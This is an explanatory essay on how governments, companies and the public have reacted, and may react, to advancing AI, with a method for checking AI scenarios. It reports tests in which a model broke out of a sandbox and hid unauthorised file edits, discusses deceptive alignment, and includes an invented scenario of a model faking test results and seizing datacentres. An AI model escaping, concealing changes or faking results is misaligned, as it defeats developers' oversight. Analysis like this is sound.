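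He doesn't expect experts to settle the matter either. A government that waited for a stable expert estimate would wait a long time. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. AI researchers in one survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all work within either 44 or 121 years, depending on how the question described that work. One reader thought the gap came partly from the earlier questions, since the researchers who gave the later date had first estimated when several individual jobs would be automated.

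The history of nuclear energy also weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a government acted without common knowledge. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and by October Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium. Most of the world learned of the bomb only from the headlines about Hiroshima. A few well-placed people were enough to start a reaction, though that reaction became a race to build the weapon.

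Katja Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) examines the fire alarm argument at length. One reader saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something creates common knowledge, and cited COVID-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The response to ozone depletion is a partial exception, since the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

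People could also build an alarm for AI. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we obey fire alarms partly because we have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could agree on a test result that would trigger a pause, and rehearse their response. The choice of test might be somewhat arbitrary, but they could argue about it before anyone had to act.

### What warning shots change

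People who expect a slow takeoff often think visible harm from weaker systems will serve as a warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are reactive by design and find it hard to justify rules against an abstract risk. After an incident, campaigners can ask officials to respond to a failure that has already happened, and measures that had seemed impossible, such as a pause, may become open to discussion.

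Accidents have made other technologies safer. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits regulation and international safety protocols with helping to make aviation more than 1,000 times safer. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

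The Apollo example comes from *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AI companies can learn in the same way. Engineers understood every part of the Apollo capsule, but when an AI misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Aviation also had many crashes to learn from, none of which threatened everyone.

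*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event would have to meet to lead to effective limits on AI. It would have to be likely to happen, come early enough, make a visceral impression, and be sudden and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone would need to have a policy ready.

A pandemic engineered with AI would shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Scientists still dispute the origins of COVID-19 and even of the 1918 flu. Hospitals and drug companies would also use AI to fight the disease, which could make AI more popular. If AI helped shut down a power grid, investigators could probably trace its role more easily, but companies and governments would most likely respond by buying more AI for defence.

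These criteria are demanding because the post counts only restraints on AI development as success. A government that secured its power grid after an attack would not meet them, even though it had dealt with the danger it saw. The post gives good reason to doubt that a cyberattack would lead to a ban on superintelligence, but much less reason to think that governments would do nothing.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* notes that after a near miss, some people conclude that they were lucky and others that the danger was overblown. People still disagree this way about the Cold War's nuclear close calls.

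A warning can also become a political dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious. They argue that even a small chance that such work had caused COVID-19 should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 the research was still going on with few limits worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The issue had also become more partisan. The pandemic did lead to some other preparation. A reader of the sceptical post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* believed that American politicians had approved billions of dollars for it, though far less than a proposed $30 billion. The reader added that nobody had shown how hard campaigners had tried to get more.

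Finally, countries may respond by racing. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had passed a law to greatly increase funding for science education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The United States noticed, agreed and acted very quickly, with the aim of overtaking the Soviet Union. An alarming new Chinese AI could have the same effect in Washington.

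How quickly a warning shot changes policy also depends on what powers officials already have. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. About three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. The attack also led Congress to pass a broader reporting law in March 2022, but the law left the details to another agency. In 2025 that agency postponed the final rule until 2026, more than four years after the attack.

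### Shorter lags and longer deadlines

AI could speed up the reaction too. Developers can give the operators of power grids and water systems early access to a new model, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Governments have already used AI to work faster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes the US military's Maven system, in which image recognition made target selection ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster.

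But AI helps more with some steps than with others. Suppose it makes noticing and carrying out ten times faster in the 18-month example, while politicians take as long as before to agree and decide. The lag falls to

0.2 + 6 + 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 11.7 months

At today's doubling time, the horizon would then grow about 9.5-fold during the lag, instead of 32-fold. But if AI also doubled the speed of AI research, the horizon would grow about 90-fold, and the government would fall further behind than before despite reacting faster.

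Some improvements don't depend on AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rules for handling AI incidents and cites the reporting requirements for American nuclear plants. A duty to report would help officials notice problems inside a company, but they would still have to agree on what the reports meant.

People can also give themselves more time by slowing the technology down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, genetically modified food and nuclear power. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite the profit in it, but few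 of them involved rivals who each feared that the other would gain a decisive military advantage.

Grace also criticises treating a delay as worthless unless it can last forever. If a government needs 18 months to react and has only 12, a delay of a little over six months is enough.

A commenter on Martin's essay was less hopeful about a last-minute ban, because if governments waited until AI was within a factor of 10 or 100 of superintelligence, better algorithms could soon close the gap without more computing power. Suppose a ban limits developers to a tenth of the computing power they would need, and better algorithms cut that need by two-thirds every year. The ban would hold for about two years, or about four if the limit were a hundredth. Even two years is longer than the 18-month lag, so a government that began work immediately could use the time to put a more durable rule in place.

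## How have governments, firms and publics reacted to AI so far?

By November 2023, Matthew Barnett thought events had refuted the assumption that humanity would pay little attention to AI risk. His evidence in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* came almost entirely from that year. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety. Prominent AI scientists had warned in a joint statement that AI could cause human extinction, and an open letter had called for a pause in training larger models. Congress had held a hearing, and the press was covering AI constantly. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, so Barnett expected governments to do much more as it grew more powerful.

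Barnett also put the chance at 60 to 90 percent that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception by AI models before 2035, a kind of rule that pessimists thought governments would never manage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told him that he still didn't expect any system of tests that could catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only so that its developers will trust it. Under the rules Barnett imagined, developers might have to put a model through realistic simulations, question it after altering its internal settings (he compared this to getting it drunk), have a second AI check its answers for lies, or search its inner workings for hidden motives. He did not claim that any of these tests would be foolproof.

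Barnett's reasons were that people plan ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve visibly over years, and that nobody wants to be killed. He expected that if deception proved very hard to detect, researchers would show this in experiments and regulators would tighten their rules. He advised people who worry about AI to spend less effort on getting rules passed and more on making them good.

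### Would governments have acted anyway?

Barnett thought the timing showed that new language models had prompted the reaction, rather than a special push by campaigners. Ulrik Horn, a reader of the essay, suspected that campaigners deserved more credit. He pointed to a ranking of think tanks working on AI that placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, both known for their work on extinction risk, above the much older Chatham House. Another reader, Siebe Rozendal, distrusted the ranking because some little-known institutes did surprisingly well in it. But he agreed that years of groundwork had made it easier for respected scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to speak out.

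Rough evidence from Europe and China suggests that governments would probably have regulated AI in some form without the campaigners. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before most politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. In 2023 China, where the campaigners had far less influence, required companies to check the data and outputs of generative models. The parts of Biden's order that dealt with extreme risks are harder to explain without the campaigners.

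Even if campaigners caused the policies, Barnett's evidence still counts against the assumption that humanity will be inattentive, because a forecaster has to predict what campaigners will do too. But his advice to move on to other problems would then be harder to defend, because new rules may stop passing if campaigners follow it.

Harrison Durland agreed that the news should unsettle the pessimists, but asked how often political talk leads to action. He feared that rules would arrive late, be weakened or address lesser risks, and that governments would then move on to the next crisis. On another forum where Barnett had posted *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one commenter admitted underestimating how much regulation would come and how quickly, but still thought Barnett was "counting our chickens before they hatch". The commenter could imagine a government passing mostly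 sensible rules with a huge gap on open-source models.

Greg Colbourn thought governments were neglecting the hard part of the problem, since nobody at the British summit had seriously considered a moratorium on the most advanced AI. He estimated that people were accepting about a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, at least 1,000 times the risk they accept from nuclear power. Barnett had already said that he saw no strong evidence that making AI safe was so difficult that it required an indefinite worldwide pause. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, and evidence about what governments have done can't settle that.

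Sammy Martin, who had argued in an essay on COVID-19 that people react strongly to imminent danger, agreed with Barnett. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was already planning tests for models that deceive their operators, before anyone had seen deceptive alignment in practice. Martin thought this disproved the view that officials would never worry about deception. He thought people had been pessimistic earlier because they could see in 2021 how powerful AI would become, watched governments do nothing and concluded that governments were incapable. In his view, officials hadn't yet understood the evidence.

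Two influential models of when AI will transform the economy, Bio Anchors and the Compute-Centric Framework, have no variable for a political reaction. A commenter called JWS wanted that limitation stated prominently. A forecaster who takes a date from such a model implicitly assumes that nobody will slow the technology down.

### What became of the evidence

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026), which ended the requirement for AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The summits continued, but France renamed the February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. Neither the United States nor Britain signed its closing statement. No leading company adopted the pause of at least six months that the open letter had asked for. Three years after the hearing,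 Congress was still discussing drafts of a law on the most advanced models.

The next two years therefore went more as Durland feared than as Barnett expected. But some of the institutions survived. Britain's institute and its American counterpart both kept testing models under new names, the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Barnett's forecast about deception has until the end of 2034, and the lack of a federal rule so far says little about it. Suppose the chance of such a rule is the same every year for 11 years. A 60 percent chance over the whole period leaves a 40 percent chance of no rule, and a 90 percent chance leaves 10 percent. The chance of no rule in the first three years is then

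0.4^(3/11) ≈ 0.78 or 0.1^(3/11) ≈ 0.53

Even by Barnett's most confident estimate, the first three years were slightly more likely than not to pass without such a rule. He also expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so an early rule was even less likely.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, mostly expect the United States to regulate AI in the long run. In early 2026 they gave an 82 percent chance that it would adopt rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035. Manifold has many such questions, including *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* Traders also gave an 82 percent chance of federal testing requirements for the most advanced models by 2028, and a 49 percent chance of compulsory licences by then. But they gave only a 23 percent chance of a federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026. Markets like these can have few traders,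 so the numbers are only a rough guide.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception if they find it, but the law does not prescribe the tests that Barnett had in mind.

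### Two months in 2026

The fastest American reaction to AI followed a demonstration of its abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including in every major operating system and web browser. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by forecasters who had contributed to the timelines for *AI 2027*, describes two tests of the model. When researchers told it to try to break out of a restricted environment, it combined four flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. In another test, it edited files it was not supposed to touch and hid the changes without being told to.

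Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected competitors to catch up in 6 to 18 months.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In early June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. CGTN reports that he told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could find and fix software flaws together. The order's timing and its emphasis on such flaws suggest that Mythos helped prompt it, although officials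 may have been planning some of it already.

That week, OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal rules, its chief executive Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft law (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

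The table compares these reactions with earlier ones. For the first three, the delay runs from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Reaction | What prompted it | Time until it took effect | Binding on developers? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Progress in language models | 11 months | Partly, until January 2025 | Gave officials test results for a time |
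| California's law, in force January 2026 | The same | 37 months | Yes | Brings safety plans and incidents into view |
| EU rules for the most capable models, enforceable from August 2026 | The same | 44 months | Yes | Requires incident reports, with doubts about which incidents count |
| Pentagon's action against Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on use | None, if a judge's block holds | Blocked by a court | Would have weakened safeguards |
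| Anthropic's limits on Mythos, April 2026 | Its skill at hacking | Before any public release | No | Gave defenders a head start |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | Possibly Mythos | About 1 month | No | Let officials examine models earlier |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Probably Mythos | About 2 months | No | Organised joint repair of software flaws |
| Draft federal law, June 2026 | Progress in AI generally | Not in effect | Not yet | None yet |

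Two months is very fast for a government. The White House saved time by asking for cooperation, so it didn't need a majority in Congress or the consent of companies that wanted to stay out. Lawmakers in California and Europe took three to four years to produce binding rules for developers.

### What the American government wanted

Voluntary rules are also hard for outsiders to check. The June order rested on a framework that gave the federal government priority access to the most advanced models, but the administration kept the text confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether companies were following it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

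The administration was slow to regulate partly because much of it opposed regulation. A week before the June order, David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House also proposed a national policy that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If Congress passed the override without an equally strong federal law, American developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

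The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a classification normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company remove safeguards. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. By April, federal judge Rita Lin had blocked the supply chain designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

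Everyone in this dispute was paying attention to AI. Officials had noticed how useful it was and acted within weeks to get fewer limits on it. Adding an attentive government to an AI scenario could therefore easily make the outcome worse.

### Europe's slower and stronger rules

European lawmakers had to revise their draft AI Act at the last minute after ChatGPT appeared, because it barely covered general-purpose models. The rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. These rules are the strongest on the list because companies can't sell in Europe without following them.

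Developers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property or the environment. If a model escaped from a test and nobody was hurt, a company could argue that it had nothing to report. Regulators would then not learn of the kind of near miss that gives them time to prepare. LawAI recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies better incentives to report voluntarily.

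### How much do people care?

Americans have grown warier of AI as they have learned more about it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70 percent say they know at least something about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. Compared with past years, more Americans think AI does more harm than good and will reduce the number of jobs, and fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly.

But hardly any Americans consider AI the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* survey for September 2026, five months after the news about Mythos, 1 percent named "advancement of computers/technology", the category nearest to AI. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

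Politicians can safely ignore a worry that decides almost nobody's vote, but the question understates how much people care. Only 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change that month, yet governments have passed many laws about them. A few motivated people can have more influence than many who are only mildly concerned.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centres, estimated that residents and local officials had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects by March 2025. Most of these people objected to noise, water use, electricity prices or the loss of farmland rather than to the dangers in AI scenarios. If enough of them succeed, they could still slow AI by making computing power scarcer, an effect that forecasters would miss if they looked only for people who fear rogue AI.

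### What *AI 2027* expected of the public and the government

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, also expected a muted public response. In 2025 it stood by a prediction that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the most important problem in 2027, even once AI could hack by itself. It reasoned that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret and that answers to the Gallup question are hard to shift. The 20 percent in the story comes only after a whistleblower's leak, so the 4 percent presumably describes the months before. The poll category nearest to AI is at 1 percent, so the prediction looks reasonable so far.

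Critics disagreed about whether the scenario underestimated or overestimated the public's reaction. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated how unhappy people would be about AI hackers. Max Harms, a writer on AI safety, thought people would fail to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and the Gallup results give this some support. He also thought AI companies would be more popular than the scenario suggests. The scenario gives its leading company a net approval rating of −35 percent in July 2027, and OpenAI's was already −24 percent in the spring of 2025, which counts against his view.

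Another critic, Anton Leicht, expected society to slow AI down automatically. As more people used it, he argued, companies would use more of their computing power to serve customers, start-ups would turn into cautious corporations, and the public would push back. The AI Futures Project accepted that these effects were real but thought they would come too late, because most of the progress would happen in private and take only about a year. Leicht answered that investors and governments would not keep supporting such expensive projects unless they saw products that worked. The dispute is about whether a company can get far ahead without showing anybody what it has built. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but announced the model's abilities and gave dozens of other organisations access.

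The scenario expected the Pentagon to act later than it did. Kokotajlo and colleagues had the Defense Department quietly expand its contracts with the leading company in late 2026, but Anthropic's contract came more than a year before that. FutureSearch also sees a parallel between the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the fictional OpenBrain's removal of employees who sympathise with AI safety. The resemblance is loose, because OpenBrain feared leaks while the Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use a product. Still, people in power treated concern about safety as a form of disloyalty in both cases.

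The threat to use the Defense Production Act is a similar case. In the story, the government considers using the law to take computing power from weaker companies and give it to OpenBrain. In reality, it threatened to use the law against a leading developer's safeguards. A grader would count the story as correct on this point only by checking whether officials had mentioned the Act and ignoring what they wanted it for.

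The scenario's account of China looks weakest. In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave only a 9 percent chance that China would nationalise its AI research by the end of the year, as it starts to do in the story. FutureSearch had heard little from China and concluded from this that the country would probably matter less than the story suggests. That inference is risky because a secret project would also produce little news.

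### Who marked the predictions?

The most detailed assessment of AI 2027 is by AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) judged most of the story's non-numerical predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. Almost none of these concerned governments or the public, because the story's political events begin in 2026. The most relevant prediction here put rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leading company, but AI Futures Project estimated that the real gap was 0 to 2 months. A company that pauses alone therefore has less time before rivals catch up than OpenBrain would have had.

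An independent reader in Hamburg has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. By his count, most predictions about what AI can do were running late in spring 2026, while those about security and government were on time or early. He collected his evidence with the help of AI agents and approved each change of status himself. Governments may therefore have got involved when AI was less powerful than the scenario predicted. But the tracker records only whether something happened, so it doesn't show whether early government involvement protected anyone.

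In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take over the race with a formal project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. One independent assessment in mid-2026, written with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, rated this forecast as open because security agencies were more involved than before but no such project existed. The agreements with companies and the dispute with Anthropic suggest a government that buys, tests and threatens rather than builds, though there is still time for the forecast to come true.

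### The 2021 forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) had already tried to predict reactions to AI in *What 2026 looks like*, which described each year from 2022 to 2026 by building on the imagined events of the year before. He predicted that Russia, political campaigns and technology companies would use AI to spread propaganda. By 2026 many countries would have rules against it, but these would be patchy and often unenforced. Western governments would be close to paralysis because politicians had absorbed the propaganda themselves, and the internet would have split into separate territories for the left, the right, China and Russia.

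Early in 2026, Kokotajlo went over the results of his forecast with the journalist Clara Collier. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he was mostly wrong about propaganda, though he admits that nobody outside the companies and bot farms can measure it well. He had seen technology companies moderating political speech in 2021 and assumed they would do more of it with better tools. Instead, moderation fell out of favor, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies began to support Trump. Kokotajlo's assumption that the trend would continue made his forecast of society too gloomy.

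Kokotajlo foresaw the conflict between the United States and China over computer chips, but he placed it in 2024, and the American government restricted chip exports in October 2022. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, lists the same two mistakes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and calls the rest of the essay astonishingly accurate. Neither Kokotajlo nor Alexander is a neutral judge of the essay, but both mention the export controls, where Kokotajlo underestimated how quickly a government would react.

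The essay was more accurate about how people would respond to strange AI behaviour. In Kokotajlo's version of 2025, researchers invent situations in which an AI will lie or press a button to kill everyone. The results do not shock people, because other researchers can invent situations in which it refuses or says almost anything else. Collier thought this had happened a good deal in 2025. This ambiguity also explains why Mythos got a quicker response than earlier experiments on deception. Engineers could check each software flaw and had an obvious way to fix it, whereas people argued about what an AI's lie in an artificial test meant.

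### Does more government mean slower AI?

The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, almost 18 months after publishing *AI 2027*. His testimony is evidence that politicians are paying attention, but Durland's question about how often attention leads to action applies here too.

In April 2025, FutureSearch expected AI to match the best human programmers, at much greater speed and lower cost, around 2032. It gave three reasons for expecting this later than the scenario's forecast: possible government intervention, bottlenecks in research and the pull of commercial work. A year later, all three seemed real to FutureSearch, but it doubted that they would slow AI very much and brought its forecast forward to 2031.

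It was right that governments would intervene. The harder part was to predict what they would want. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the government will step in and therefore adds two years to a forecast. If half of all likely interventions delay AI by two years and the other half speed it up by one, the average delay is only

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 years

The forecaster would have avoided sleepwalk bias and still been wrong by a year and a half.

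## How can you check whether the actors in an AI narrative react plausibly?

A reader can test an AI narrative by taking its main events one at a time and asking who would have noticed and what they would have done. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still use this test, because it accepts everything the story assumes about technology. Suppose someone publishes the following story under the title "Our best guess for 2029":

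> In January an American company, Halcyon, releases a model called Juno. In March a copy of Juno breaks out of a test and shuts down the port of Rotterdam for nine days. In June Halcyon's safety staff discover that Juno's successor has been faking its test results, but managers release it anyway because a Chinese rival is two months behind. By September the successor can find flaws in any software within minutes. In December it takes permanent control of Halcyon's datacentres and of power grids in forty countries.

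The check has six steps:

1. Decide whether the text is a forecast, a warning or a no-policy baseline.
2. List the turning points and the actors who could have changed them.
3. For each pair, ask what the actor can see, what it wants, what it can do, how long that takes and what it would change.
4. Wherever an actor does nothing, look for a stated cause.
5. Give every actor the technology that the story gives to one of them.
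6. Ask the same questions about any rescue.

The words "best guess" make the Halcyon story a forecast. If its title were "What happens if governments do nothing about AI", passive governments would be its premise, and objecting to them would miss the point. A reader could still object to passive companies, because the premise would cover only governments.

Some scenarios are none of these three things. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios for policymakers and chose not to say how likely each one was. Its team picked nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, even though they did not consider these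 futures unlikely. The number of happy and unhappy endings in such a set therefore reflects what its writers found useful, and readers can't use it to judge how people are likely to behave.

### Who could have done what

The Halcyon story has three turning points before the takeover: the shutdown of the port, the release of the successor and its leap in hacking ability. At least five actors could have responded to them.

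| Actor and event | What it can see | What it wants | What it can do | Time needed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, after March | A nine-day shutdown of its largest port | No repeat | Restrict sales of Juno | Months | Halcyon loses income but keeps working in America |
| US government, after March | The same, plus complaints from allies | Safety and a lead over China | Test the successor before release | About two months | Officials might find the faked results |
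| Halcyon's managers, in June | The safety staff's findings | A lead, but also control of their own model | Delay the release | A day | The successor stays inside the company |
| Halcyon's safety staff, after June | Managers ignoring them | To prevent harm and keep their jobs | Go to regulators or the press | Days | Everyone else learns of the danger |
| Grid operators, from September | An AI that finds flaws in minutes | To keep the power on | Use similar AI to repair their software | Months | Fewer grids fall in December |

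None of the five actors reacts as the table suggests, and the story explains only the managers' choice. An unresponsive actor is a fault only if the author leaves its behaviour unexplained, so the author still needs to account for the other four. The White House took only about two months to respond to Mythos, which had not caused a disaster, so readers would want to know why it ignored a nine-day shutdown of a major port. The author could explain, for example, that investigators blamed a criminal gang or that Halcyon hid Juno's role.

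A cause of inaction also has to apply to the actor in question and last as long as the inaction does. Fear of China could explain why the US government holds back, but not why a grid operator leaves its software unrepaired. A general election might distract a government for two months, but it wouldn't explain inaction from March to December.

The Centre for Future Generations followed a similar rule for technology. When a scenario had no powerful downloadable models, the Centre explained why. It was less thorough about the public, leaving "public backlash" out of its nine core factors because it saw backlash mainly as an influence on other things, such as the chance of a treaty. It also defined backlash as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. Much weaker opposition could still change a law or block a datacentre, so a reader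 who checks these scenarios should add the public back as an actor.

The fifth step comes from Vitalik Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*. If Juno's successor can find flaws in any software within minutes, the Chinese rival should be able to do the same by November, and Halcyon's customers can do it from September. Grid operators therefore have up to three months to use this ability for defence. But after finding a flaw in a power station's software, engineers still have to write a repair, test it and install it without cutting off the power. With the same technology, some of the forty countries would probably save their grids, and the author should say which ones and why the others failed.

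### How likely is it that nobody reacts?

Each of the five non-reactions may look plausible on its own. Suppose each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent. The probability of all five is then

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

An author who judges the steps one at a time can easily miss this, because every step is more likely than not.

The combined probability can be much higher if the non-reactions share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance of a fierce race with China, and that all five actors stay passive if it happens and react if it doesn't. Each non-reaction still has a probability of 0.7, and so does the combination of all five. If the race instead makes each actor independently 95 percent likely to stay passive, the chance that all five do so is about 0.7 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.54.

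In the Halcyon story, the race can explain the behaviour of the American government and the managers, but not that of the other three actors. One shared cause for two actors and separate causes for three gives

0.7 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24

The author could raise this number by finding a cause that affects more of the actors. For instance, if nobody outside Halcyon learns that Juno shut down the port, the European Union and the United States have the same good reason to leave the company alone.

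A takeover can be likely even when it is unlikely that every actor stays passive, because reactions can fail. Suppose each of five actors has an independent 0.3 chance of reacting, and each reaction has a 0.5 chance of preventing the takeover. Each actor then fails to prevent it with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and all five fail with probability 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. Somebody reacts 83 percent of the time, but the takeover still happens 44 percent of the time. Showing that somebody would react therefore reveals a fault in the story, but doesn't show that its ending is unlikely.

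### Adding up the pressures on an actor

Alarm and rivalry push a government in opposite directions, and a writer may find it hard to judge which will have the stronger effect. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method for such cases. Analysts list the relevant factors and the possible states of each. Experts then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analysts add up the scores each state receives from the states in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if no factor has a state with a higher total than the one the scenario assigns to it.

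In symbols, let *zᵢ* be the state of factor *i* in the scenario, and let *Cᵢⱼ*(*k*, *l*) be the score that state *k* of factor *i* gives to state *l* of factor *j*. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every alternative state *l*,

Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) ≥ Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*)

Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. In one scenario, Helen agrees, Max disagrees and Tom is indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her view adds 3 to his score for agreeing, while Max's view subtracts 2. The scenario is inconsistent because Tom is indifferent even though agreeing scores +1 and indifference scores 0. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent.

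A government in an AI scenario can be scored in the same way. Suppose public alarm gives +2 to "government restricts AI" and −2 to "government stays passive". With no other influence, passivity scores lower than restriction, so an alarmed public and a passive government are inconsistent. A race with China changes the result:

| Influence | Government restricts AI | Government stays passive |
|---|---|---|
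| Public alarm | +2 | −2 |
| Race with China | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

Passivity is now consistent, but this result depends on how strong the race's influence is. If the race scored −2 and +2, both totals would be zero and either choice would be consistent. If it scored −1 and +1, passivity would be inconsistent again. Anyone who argues that the government would stay passive therefore has to justify giving the race a score of 3.

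The government's choice can also affect public alarm. Suppose a passive government allows more accidents, so passivity gives +1 to high alarm and −1 to low alarm, and restricting does the opposite. Low alarm gives −1 to restricting and +1 to passivity. Without the race, none of the four combinations is consistent. Alarm leads to restrictions, restrictions calm the public, the government lifts them, and accidents bring the alarm back. Weimer-Jehle calls a repeating sequence like this a cyclic attractor. COVID-19 restrictions came and went in a similar way. With the race, the only consistent combination is an alarmed public with a passive government.

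Cross-impact balance can make it practical to check millions of scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a set of 14 factors with 47 possible states, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Experts would need to judge only about 2,000 pairs of states, and a computer could then check the combinations. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* used the method to score an older set of IPCC emissions scenarios. Critics had complained that climate researchers lacked a good way to ensure their storylines were consistent.

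The scores are still judgements, and some are entered without knowing the answer. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which applies the method to 11 global systems, explains that a zero can mean the team expected little influence, expected influences that cancel out, or was too uncertain to judge. The calculation treats all three alike. If experts enter zero because nobody knows how courts would respond to an AI accident, the result will look as if courts don't matter.

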